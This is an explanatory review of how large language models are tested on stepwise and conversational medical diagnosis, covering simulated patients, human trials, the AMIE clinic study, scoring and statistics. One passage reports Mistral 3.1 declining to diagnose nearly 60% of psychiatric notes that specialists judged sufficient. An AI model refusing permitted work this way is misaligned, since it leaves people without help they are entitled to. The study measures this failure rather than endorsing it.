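*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called CRAFT-MD. It uses 2,000 written cases, 1,800 from MedQA and the rest on skin diseases. A language model plays the patient, answering from the written case in everyday words. The model under test asks questions until it is confident of a diagnosis, and another model marks the diagnosis. The system can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days. Johri and colleagues estimate that people would need about 500 hours just to play the patients.

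The table shows how often GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave the right diagnosis.

| What GPT-4 received | With four answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

When GPT-4 was given answer options, having to hold a conversation lowered its score by 19.3 points. Summarising the conversation in one paragraph recovered 4.2 points, so about a fifth of the loss came from trouble combining details scattered across the dialogue. Because the summary contained only what the simulated patient had revealed, most of the remaining loss probably came from findings the patient never revealed.

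GPT-4 may have had no way to learn some of the facts in the exam cases. It was instructed to ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, but many cases also include examination findings and test results, which a patient may not know. The 19.3-point gap is therefore probably due both to poor questioning and to missing facts that no interview would have supplied.

A later experiment suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on how the simulated patient behaves. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, gave 1,273 MedQA cases to six models from 2024. Each model talked with a simulated patient for three rounds and then chose an answer. Accuracy stayed within six points of the models' scores on the written cases, and GPT-4o answered 82.3% of the cases correctly.

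Both experiments tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, though perhaps in different versions. Its score fell from 65.7% to 46.7% in CRAFT-MD but was 64.0% after it talked to Zuo's patient. That patient began with a detailed account that included the medical history and diagnostic findings, so the model had little left to ask. Zuo's experiment mostly tests whether a model can follow what a patient tells it, while CRAFT-MD also tests whether it asks the right questions.

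Neither experiment included a leading model from 2026. MIRA, the Heidelberg system, also had to question a patient simulator and still diagnosed more accurately than a panel of doctors, so GPT-4's drop is a poor guide to current systems.

### The same facts in a patient's words

Wording can affect a diagnosis even when the patient leaves nothing out. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinical one, a patient under strain from money and work, and a patient who talked about family and tradition and described symptoms in metaphors. A separate program checked that each retelling kept every original fact. Three physicians reviewed the retellings of 100 cases and found nothing missing.

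Twelve models averaged 63.5% accuracy when cases were written in a clinical voice, 54.6% in the voice of a patient worried about money, and 53.1% in the voice of a patient who used metaphors. On average, the patients' voices led to 26% more wrong answers than the clinical one. One clinical vignette about a person with dementia includes "no hallucinations", which becomes "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in the patient's version. Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease after the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, after the patient's.

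The patients' versions were also over twice as long as the clinical ones, often left out the exact age, and usually added details such as a home remedy. But the gap was still 6.5 points in the cases where both patients gave their age and added at most one relevant detail. In the 84 cases where the program had copied the entire original vignette onto the end of the story about money and work, the models still did 6.8 points worse on that story than on the clinical version.

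A language model wrote these patients' "own words", and the physicians rated the clinical voice as the most realistic of the three. The models tested were also small, with at most 24 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The larger ones were more accurate, but their gap was just as large. The results don't show whether the best models of 2026 have the same weakness.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient talked closed only 14% of the gap. Having a model rewrite the story as a vignette and answer from the rewrite closed about half of it. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 also did better with a summary, which is consistent with this result. But when rewriting, the models sometimes invented plausible details that the patient had never mentioned.

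### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

Some patients arrive with a diagnosis in mind. The breathless woman might say that her heart is playing up again and mention her leg only in passing. In a second version of their experiment, Zuo and colleagues had the simulated patient believe a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The patient stressed the findings that fitted this belief and played down the others without leaving them out.

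GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell the least, from 72.8% to 65.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell the most, from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Zuo and colleagues also report that over a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as evidence that the models were conforming to it. But each question had only three wrong options, so a third of errors would match by chance, and the patient's option was the most tempting of the three. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient influenced the models.

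Instructions to watch for bias helped little. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most models when the researchers had a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, give the final answer from the transcript. The transcripts therefore often contained the facts needed for the diagnosis, though part of the gain may reflect o1-mini's greater skill at diagnosis.

These simulated patients never gave up their belief, which makes the test harsher than most consultations. Patients can also mislead a system into treating their condition as less serious than it is. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, rated up to 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Its recommendations also changed when patients played down their symptoms.

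### What people found out with a chatbot's help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with people instead of simulators. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

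The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a web search. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each step.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
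| The model, while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 points on average between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. The larger loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

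To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

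The second loss arose partly because participants had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were right, barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as participants using a model. The groups did not differ clearly in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants using a model chose it less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

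All three models are now old. They were also general chatbots, which nobody had set up to take a medical history. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether those models will help people more.

The participants weren't ill, either. They had the facts of the case in writing, whereas a patient has to remember them. A patient also has much more reason to get the answer right. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) gives similar cautions about its own online volunteers, who had less at stake than patients and less reason to want a doctor's approval, and who probably felt less emotion.

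### AMIE, from actors to a clinic

A system designed to interview patients should lose less information than a general chatbot that waits for patients to volunteer it. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is one such system. In early studies, where trained actors played patients in text chats, AMIE did better at diagnosis than primary care doctors, though the doctors also had to type.

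*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) removed that handicap by using live video. Across 100 scenarios with actors, AMIE matched or exceeded the doctors in core clinical skills, but the doctors were better at building rapport. AMIE still had trouble with rapid movement and fine anatomical detail, so it might miss a slightly swollen calf.

Before the video study appeared, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested a text version with real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Google announced the study's publication in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). The patients were adults with an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided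 that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. Of 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

Each patient talked with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. AMIE kept a working list of diagnoses and chose questions to fill gaps in the history. It then summarised the history for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript, including those suggestions.

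A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and would stop it if someone seemed in immediate danger, if the chat badly upset the patient, if it might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that this supervision worked.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The first version of the paper describes three chats in which the supervisor added or corrected something, including one where AMIE placed a past operation in the future. The Live Well News article *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such chats in the *Lancet* version. The breathless woman would probably have gone to an emergency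 department instead, so the study provides little evidence of how safely AMIE would handle someone like her.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and in the top seven in 90%. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the diagnosis in their records was a doctor's judgement.

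Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. Doctors reported reading the transcript in 44 visits, and in 57% of these they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the agreement between AMIE and the final diagnosis may therefore come from doctors adopting AMIE's suggestions.

In a blinded comparison, other physicians found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. AMIE had only the chat, whereas the doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's transcript. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care.

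AMIE's confidence rose during a chat whether or not its diagnosis was right. In the successful chats, its list of possible diagnoses was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in the unsuccessful ones. Similarly, the doctors Barrows observed did better when they thought of the right disease early.

### What simulated patients hide

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while real people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The simulated participants were much better at picking up a correct suggestion and passing it on. A test that used only simulated participants would have hidden much of the loss that occurs when real people miss a correct suggestion or don't pass it on.

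The simulated participants were also more consistent than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, each run ten times, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their scores did not predict which scenarios would make it hard for real people to name a condition, and only weakly predicted which would make it hard to choose what to do. A developer who used simulated participants to find the most dangerous scenarios could therefore pick the wrong ones.

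Simulators also tend to be too precise. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) compared an existing simulator with a version that described symptoms more vaguely. Three physicians judged replies from both in 41 conversations. They preferred the vaguer patient in 19 and the original in 10, and rated the two comparable in the other 12. The physicians said vagueness made the conversation feel authentic. But only the last reply differed between the versions, so the comparison can't show whether either behaved like a patient throughout a conversation.

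If a simulated patient gives all its information unprompted, a model can get the full history despite asking poor questions, as with Zuo's cooperative patient. A simulator may also answer badly worded questions that a real patient might misunderstand. If a model asks the breathless woman about "unilateral oedema", a simulator will probably mention her swollen calf, but the woman herself might say no because she doesn't know the term.

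Simulators can also make a model look worse than it is. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* lists invented facts, inaccurate clinical details and inconsistent characters among simulators' known faults. If the simulator wrongly denies that the woman has had surgery, and the model misses her embolism as a result, the miss will count as the model's mistake.

Chouayfati and colleagues try to control these faults in MTDiag, a collection of cases for testing diagnostic conversations, by preparing the patient's sentences in advance. A language model writes several versions of each finding in a case. It was trained on people's messages to ChatGPT, so its sentences can be colloquial and incomplete. During the test, a second model chooses the reply to each question from this fixed set. This makes the patient less likely to invent symptoms, though the second model could still choose a reply that doesn't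 answer the question.

MTDiag links questions and findings to standard medical codes, which lets researchers judge an AI's questions as well as its diagnosis. In one example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. One AI asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and vision, and gets the diagnosis right. Another asks about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. Researchers can see from the codes that the second AI asked nothing about the symptoms of arteritis.

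The cases come from 68,346 real emergency patients, about 400 published case reports and 1.3 million synthetic patients. The researchers removed emergency patients who had arrived by ambulance or were in extreme pain, because they would be unlikely to type to a chatbot. About 95% of the cases are synthetic, and each synthetic patient opens with a randomly chosen finding instead of the problem that worries them most. A synthetic version of the breathless woman might mention her hip operation first.

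Human actors avoid some of these problems, but they know their part and have no illness to worry about. Real patients in the Boston clinic tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Patients with such doubts may hold back facts that an actor would readily give.

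Two people had to leave the clinic study because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. One raised a matter related to pregnancy, and the other a mental health problem. A simulator that works from a written complaint would not normally produce a different one.

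## How to build and judge a stepwise test

A stepwise test either releases a case in parts or makes the AI ask for them. The builder has to choose where the cases come from, how to divide them and when to ask for a diagnosis. These choices can affect the results as much as the choice of model does. In MINT, for example, GPT-5-mini's first answer was much more accurate when the question came last.

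### Choosing the cases and cutting them up

Exam questions are plentiful and have agreed answers, but their writers have already removed most of the confusing detail. Published case reports have much more detail and usually a well-established diagnosis, but journals prefer to publish unusual cases. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models giving second opinions as a simulated panel of specialists, warns that its journal cases don't reproduce routine paperwork, time pressure or the usual frequency of diseases. Hospital records reflect all three, but they are private, and the recorded diagnosis may be wrong.

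*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle doubtful diagnoses. Its psychiatric test, Safe-Psych, uses 1,048 notes from a Romanian hospital. Two psychiatrists read each anonymised note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis, which one, and how early in the note there was enough information to make it. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements. These judgements were used as the right answers instead of the hospital's diagnoses, because the hospital's doctors had met the patients and may have known things that never reached the notes.

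This is expensive, but the model then only has to find what a specialist could find in the same text. It also shows how high a score can reasonably go. When both psychiatrists thought a note was sufficient, they chose the same full diagnostic code 79.9% of the time, so a model that agrees with one of them in 80% of cases is doing about as well as the other.

The next choice is how much information to release at a time. Safe-Psych uses three to five sections per patient, while MedEVM releases about 26 separate findings. Large releases resemble a referral letter or a batch of blood results. Small releases show more exactly which finding changed a model's answer, but they also give the model more chances to answer too soon. A model with a 5% chance of answering too soon at each early release would do so in 14% of cases with three early releases, and in 54% of cases with fifteen. This makes it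 hard to compare rates of premature answering between tests with different numbers of releases.

Researchers can use labels such as "physical examination" to rearrange a case or check that nothing is missing. The labels don't have to appear in the prompt, and one like "key diagnostic result" would reveal too much. The model does need to be told when the case is about to end. At the last step, Safe-Psych tells it that no more information is available, so a model that has held off answering has a cue to give its best answer or decline.

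### A fixed sequence or requests

With a fixed sequence, every model and doctor sees the same findings in the same order. If the AI has to ask for findings instead, a wrong diagnosis might mean that it asked the wrong questions or that it misread the answers. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed sequence for this reason. But a fixed sequence can't show whether the AI would have thought to look at the breathless woman's legs.

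The best solution is to test the model on the same cases in three ways. Suppose it diagnoses 90% of cases correctly when it gets the full case at once, 84% when it gets the findings in a fixed sequence, and 70% when it has to request them. Receiving the findings in stages then lowers its accuracy by six percentage points, and having to choose what to request lowers it by another 14.

Every stepwise test needs the full-case run, because without it a low score may mean only that the cases are hard. *From Small to Large* cites research in which accuracy on MedQA cases could fall to less than a tenth of its original level when models had to work through them as consultations. Someone who saw only the consultation score might conclude that the models knew no medicine. If the builder has reworded the pieces of a case, the full-case run should include a version made by joining the reworded pieces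 back together, as in MINT.

Presacan and colleagues tested models on full notes and on the same notes given one section at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with full notes, but its accuracy fell the most when the sections came one at a time. Part of that drop comes from sections the model never read, because a case in Safe-Psych ends when the model gives a diagnosis.

### When to ask for a diagnosis

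A test with a question only at the end can't show how a model reasons with little information. Questioning the model after each release of information shows more of its reasoning but may change the result. A model that has just written "heart failure" will see that answer when it reads about the calf, and may stick to it.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes how the MedEVM researchers avoided this. At each checkpoint, they copied the conversation, used the copy to measure how likely the model rated each diagnosis, and kept the result out of the original. They calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to the words of each diagnosis. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so a tester would have to ask the model for percentages in the copy instead.

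Asking what the model would do next is also useful. A doctor who puts the chance of an embolism at 37% can order a scan without settling on a diagnosis. Safe-Psych allows for this by treating a diagnosis, a request for more information and a refusal to diagnose as separate responses. When the instructions did not mention asking for more information or declining to diagnose, GPT-5.4 requested more information at the first stage in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought it necessary, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in more than half.

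Presacan and colleagues also gave the models full notes and allowed them to decline to diagnose. Most models still diagnosed over 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists thought insufficient. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. A test that counted only unjustified diagnoses would have made Mistral look safe. The 60% figure for the other models is rough, because only about 9% of the notes were insufficient.

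### Missing results and revealing ones

Models in an information-seeking test often request something the record doesn't contain. Both a reply of "not available" and an invented result can give away clues, as with Microsoft's gatekeeper. One remedy would be to draw invented results at random, at the frequencies found in real patients. One in 20 embolism patients would then get a misleading negative result on the D-dimer test described earlier.

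OncoRounds, a test with 20 blood cancer cases, handles timing more realistically. It divides each case into three rounds, in which the AI can request one item at a time (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*). About 15% of requests were for results that were not yet ready, just as a genetic test might take a week in a hospital. Another 9% led to a hint about a similar item, which is less realistic because it helps the model choose.

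The tester should record what the model asked for separately from what it received. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend this in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, though nobody has yet tested their scoring guide. If a model asks about the woman's calf and the simulator doesn't mention the swelling, they would count the request as adequate and the omission as the simulator's error.

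Other findings give the diagnosis away. This is especially likely in case reports, where captions and later sections often name the disease. In Wang and colleagues' framework, a language model first sorts the facts in the report. The AI under test receives the history, then the examination and routine laboratory results. Next it sees the medical images one by one, without captions, and describes each one. It receives the most revealing results, such as genetic tests, cultures or tissue samples, only at the last step, when the AI must give a final diagnosis.

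Even a sequence like this can leak clues about the diagnosis. The framework gives the AI the type of each image, and a scan of the lung arteries implies that someone suspected a clot. Holding back results can also change the order of events, since a doctor may get a culture result before a scan. The test then measures how well the AI does without the decisive result, which a doctor may already have had.

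Wang and colleagues scored final diagnoses for 24 cases on a scale from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing parts and wrong additions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.35 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.25. The researchers did not report how the models scored when given the whole case at once, so it is unclear whether giving them the case in stages caused the low scores. The marking was also strict, because a diagnosis that left out the disease's cause or location could fail to count as a match.

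### Which doctors to compare with

The right comparison depends on the job the AI would do. Testers should compare an AI for emergency triage with the nurses and doctors who do triage, and one for rare diseases with specialists. The doctors should see the same cases in the same stages, with the reference works they normally use, which made a clear difference in Microsoft's benchmark.

Convenient comparison groups can be misleading. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compares an AI model called Jev with readers of the New England Journal of Medicine, who voted on only 33 cases. The readers had chosen to take part, their expertise is unknown, and they could see the figures, while Jev received captions.

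### Scoring each stage

Scoring only the final diagnosis would miss most of what a stepwise test can show. The table lists six things to score, using the breathless woman as the example.

| What to score | How to judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses at each release | Compare it with a list that doctors made from the same information | Before the leg examination: heart failure, pneumonia, embolism |
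| Calibration | Check whether stated probabilities match how often the diagnosis is right | Of all patients given a 40% chance of embolism, about 40% have one |
| Stopping point | Compare it with the earliest point at which doctors thought they knew enough | Settling on heart failure before anyone has seen her legs is too early |
| Dangerous conditions missed | Count them separately | Embolism absent from the list |
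| Requests and tests | Separate essential, useful and unnecessary ones | Legs essential, brain scan unnecessary |
| Final accuracy | Compare with the confirmed diagnosis | Pulmonary embolism |

Doctors who make the reference lists should not know the final diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues would not mark down a reasonable early list for failing to rank the eventual diagnosis first. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, produces its reference lists automatically. After each of the patient's answers, it uses a database of disorders to find which ones still fit, and scores the AI's hypotheses against those. It also rewards questions about matters that are still open, but not questions about matters already covered. That is sensible with a simulator, though a real patient may give a different answer the second time.

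The target diagnosis should stay the same at every stage. In OncoRounds, the last round required a more exact diagnosis than the first, including genetic subtype and risk group. Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were only partly correct or wrong by the third. In most of these cases, the model still named the right disease but didn't add the new detail, so the drop is weak evidence that later findings misled the models. Scoring the disease and the subtype separately would have made this clear.

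A marking scheme needs clear rules for dangerous omissions. *ClinDEF* (2025), another test with simulated consultations, awards up to ten points for the list of diagnoses and names pulmonary embolism as a condition that a good list should include. Suppose a model lists only heart failure and pneumonia for the breathless woman. The marking scheme gives conflicting scores for this answer. It gives six points for two diagnoses without the critical one, fewer than three for missing a disease that must be ruled out, and zero for not considering the most dangerous diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues propose marking such errors with a separate warning that high marks elsewhere can't cancel.

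*DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test for models that read both text and images, gives three points for the exact diagnosis, with partial credit of two points for a diagnosis that lacks some detail and one for a reasonable alternative. This scoring separates a near miss from a wild guess, but a model can collect points for plausible alternatives without ever finding the disease.

A test should not score requests by quantity, because that would encourage models to order everything. This applies even though, across 32 models in OncoRounds, those that obtained more of the available information were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Jiang and colleagues would score requests by deciding in advance which are essential and giving at most two out of five to a model that misses one.

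Comparing the accuracy of on-time and premature diagnoses can also mislead. In Safe-Psych, on-time diagnoses were more accurate, perhaps partly because some patients were easy to diagnose from the first section and a diagnosis for them could never count as premature.

A model's written explanation is a poor substitute for these measures. In OncoRounds, 91% of the explanations passed a threshold for high-quality reasoning, although the best model's overall accuracy was only 68%. Explanation scores had a moderate correlation with accuracy (0.56), although Braitsch and colleagues write in their summary that the two were unrelated. But a threshold that nearly every explanation passes can do little to separate good diagnosticians from bad ones. Jiang and colleagues add that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

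### Two systems with the same final answer

Suppose two systems assess the breathless woman as her case is released in four stages: her complaint and vital signs, her past illnesses and hip operation, the examination of her legs, and a CT scan that shows a clot. After each stage, each system estimates the probability of a pulmonary embolism.

The Brier score measures how far such estimates are from the truth. For an estimated probability p, it is (1 − p)² if the patient has the disease and p² if she doesn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

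| Release | System A | Brier score | System B | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and vital signs | 10% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Past illnesses and operation | 30% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Leg examination | 60% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.90 |
| CT scan | 95% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Mean | | 0.37 | | 0.65 |

A full-case test would rate the systems equally, because both finish at 95%. The staged scores show that B lowered its probability of an embolism after receiving her history of heart failure and a hip operation, and did not change it after the calf finding. B raised it only after the scan result, which nearly established the diagnosis.

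These scores seem to reward early confidence. A system that gave 95% from the start would have a nearly perfect mean of 0.0025, although nothing in the first release justifies such certainty. Even a system that gave 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than both A and B.

The problem disappears when the test includes enough similar patients with other diseases. Suppose 12 of 100 patients with the same first release have an embolism. A system that gives every patient a 95% probability of embolism gets an average Brier score of 0.79. Giving 50% would score 0.25, and giving 12% would score 0.11. Over many patients, a system scores best by giving the probability that the evidence supports.

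A's lead at the third release is also partly luck. The earlier estimate for a patient with her leg findings was 37%, so A's 60% was too high and B's 5% too low. Across many such patients, the expected scores would be 0.29 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.23 for a system that said 37%. A is still better than B, but by much less than in the table, where they scored 0.16 and 0.90.

The Brier score doesn't measure what a doctor would do with the estimate, either. With the thresholds worked out earlier, a scan is worthwhile at any probability between 2.3% and 61%. A doctor who followed those thresholds would scan the woman whichever system's estimate they used. To test clinical usefulness, the tester should therefore also score the proposed next step.

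### How many cases are enough

A score from a limited number of cases is an estimate, and it is less certain when there are fewer cases. For a proportion p from n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 80% on 300 cases has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way. A score of 36% on 56 cases, each read once, has a margin of about 12.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 49%.

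Collecting several diagnoses of each case reduces the margin of error less than the total number of diagnoses suggests. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's benchmark, 21 doctors gave 764 diagnoses for the same 56 cases, and 19.9% were right. If the diagnoses were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 2.8 points. If every doctor succeeded and failed on the same cases, the 764 diagnoses would give no more information than 56, and the margin would be 10.5 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related observations like these.

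AI models can also answer the same case differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reports that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. It re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

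Comparing two models on the same cases gives more precise results than testing them on separate sets. Suppose one model gets 240 of 300 cases right and the other gets 252, a difference of four points. On separate sets, the margin of error for that difference would be about six points, so it could easily be chance. On the same cases, the margin depends on how often the models disagree. If only the better model is right on 16 cases and only the other is right on four, the margin shrinks to 2.9 points, and the difference is probably real. If the split is 36 to 24, the margin is five points, and the difference could still be chance.

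*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual margin-of-error formula when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model catches all 20 embolisms in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the model's true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. A test with 300 cases may therefore measure overall accuracy well but provide very little information about dangerous conditions that appear in only a small number of them.

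### Scores that mislead in any format

A larger sample doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Tests built from medical records often have this problem, because doctors write much of a record after they have formed an opinion. If the woman's doctor suspected an embolism, the notes would probably say that she had not coughed up blood and had never had a clot. An AI that reads those notes gets the answers to questions it didn't have to think of asking.

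Sometimes the record states the diagnosis. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of emergency diagnoses that takes admission as its reference point, reports that models did much worse at finding diagnoses that the record didn't state. A builder can reduce this problem by removing everything written after the chosen moment and any sentence that names the diagnosis. It is harder to remove the clues left by doctors' choices about what to ask and write down.

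Published cases may also be in a model's training data. Companies rarely disclose that data, so researchers look for indirect signs that a model has seen a case. For VivaBench, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of each case report, asked for the second sentence, and concluded that direct memorisation was unlikely. *From Small to Large* asks models to reconstruct a hidden question from its answer options. The EarlyDx study had models complete radiology reports. Because such reports share many stock phrases, it compared each result with an unrelated report as well as the real one.

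A model can fail all these checks and still have learned from a case, since it may remember which findings went with which disease but not the wording. Testers can also compare a model's results on cases published before and after its training data ends. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) does this with 61 journal cases, each run 20 times per model. The newer cases might be harder or easier, though, so the best protection is to keep collecting new ones. Testers can also make the problem worse. The AI Consilium researchers gave their models each case's title and publication number at the start, and say they can't separate memory from reasoning.

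Most tests, including Microsoft's, replace the physical examination and images with text. When Wang and colleagues showed their two models the images themselves, the models reported only about 40% of the findings in the article. Around 90% of the findings they reported were not in the article, though some may have been real details that it left out.

Many tests also contain no healthy patients. Suppose an AI detects 95% of embolisms but also diagnoses an embolism in 20% of breathless patients who don't have one. If every patient in the test has an embolism, the AI scores 95%. But among 1,000 breathless patients, 100 of whom have an embolism, it would find 95 embolisms and raise 180 false alarms, so about two thirds of its embolism diagnoses would be wrong. To detect these false alarms, the test needs to include patients whose breathlessness comes from anxiety, a cold or worsening heart failure.

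AI judges save time but add errors. In Safe-Psych, GPT-5.4 sorted the models' replies into diagnoses, requests and refusals. On a sample of 149 replies, it agreed with three human markers almost as well as they agreed with each other. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, and a model from another company would be a safer judge. Presacan and colleagues warn that small differences between models may come from the judge's mistakes. Doctors should also mark a sample of answers, including borderline ones, without knowing which system wrote them.

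### Whether AI should follow doctors' order

All of these tests assume that the order in which doctors work is worth imitating. Some of the reasons for that order also apply to AI. Scans cost money and expose patients to radiation whoever orders them. Patients tell their stories in stages and answer one question at a time. A doctor who wants help before the blood results arrive needs an AI that can reason without them. Researchers who want to compare an AI's decisions with a doctor's along the way also need both to work through the same steps.

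Other reasons apply only to people. Doctors have little time and limited memory, so they skim a long record or read it after forming a first impression. A machine can read ten years of notes, prescriptions and heart scans before the patient sits down, which is one of its main advantages. Making it wait for each page would impose a human limitation on it and might introduce the order effects that Bergus and colleagues found in doctors.

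But reading a whole record at once works only if the record contains what matters, which was one of the issues in a public exchange in 2026. Medical Economics reports that an August essay in the medical journal JAMA predicted that AI working alone might do better than doctors aided by AI. Its authors included the health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel and the researcher Abe Baker-Butler. Some of them have money at stake. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* notes that Emanuel is a partner at a firm that invests in health care and that another author runs an AI primary care company.

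The physician Robert Wachter agreed that AI often does better than doctors with "a curated set of facts", but doubted that patients could supply those facts. He pointed to the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did when given the full scenarios. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the trial tested people who passed on someone else's symptoms, and that someone who really had the worst headache of their life would have said so. That is plausible for a headache, but less convincing for the breathless woman, who thinks her sore leg comes from her exercises and has no reason to mention it.

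Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite studies of AI that gathers the history itself. In one comparison with actors as patients, specialist physicians rated AMIE's questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors. In another study, covering 461 real visits, an AI questioned patients in a structured online chat and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than the doctors', even though the doctors saw the patients afterwards and could read its advice. These studies are good evidence that AI doesn't need a doctor to prepare the facts, but in both, the AI took a history before it reached a conclusion, as doctors do.

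Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of messy cases. His main disagreement is about how much patients want from doctors beyond diagnosis, so the two sides are closer on diagnosis itself than the exchange might suggest. A test could reflect this by giving the AI everything on file at the start, then making it ask for anything new. For the breathless woman, the AI would have years of heart failure records and the surgeon's notes on her hip, but would still have to ask someone to look at her legs.
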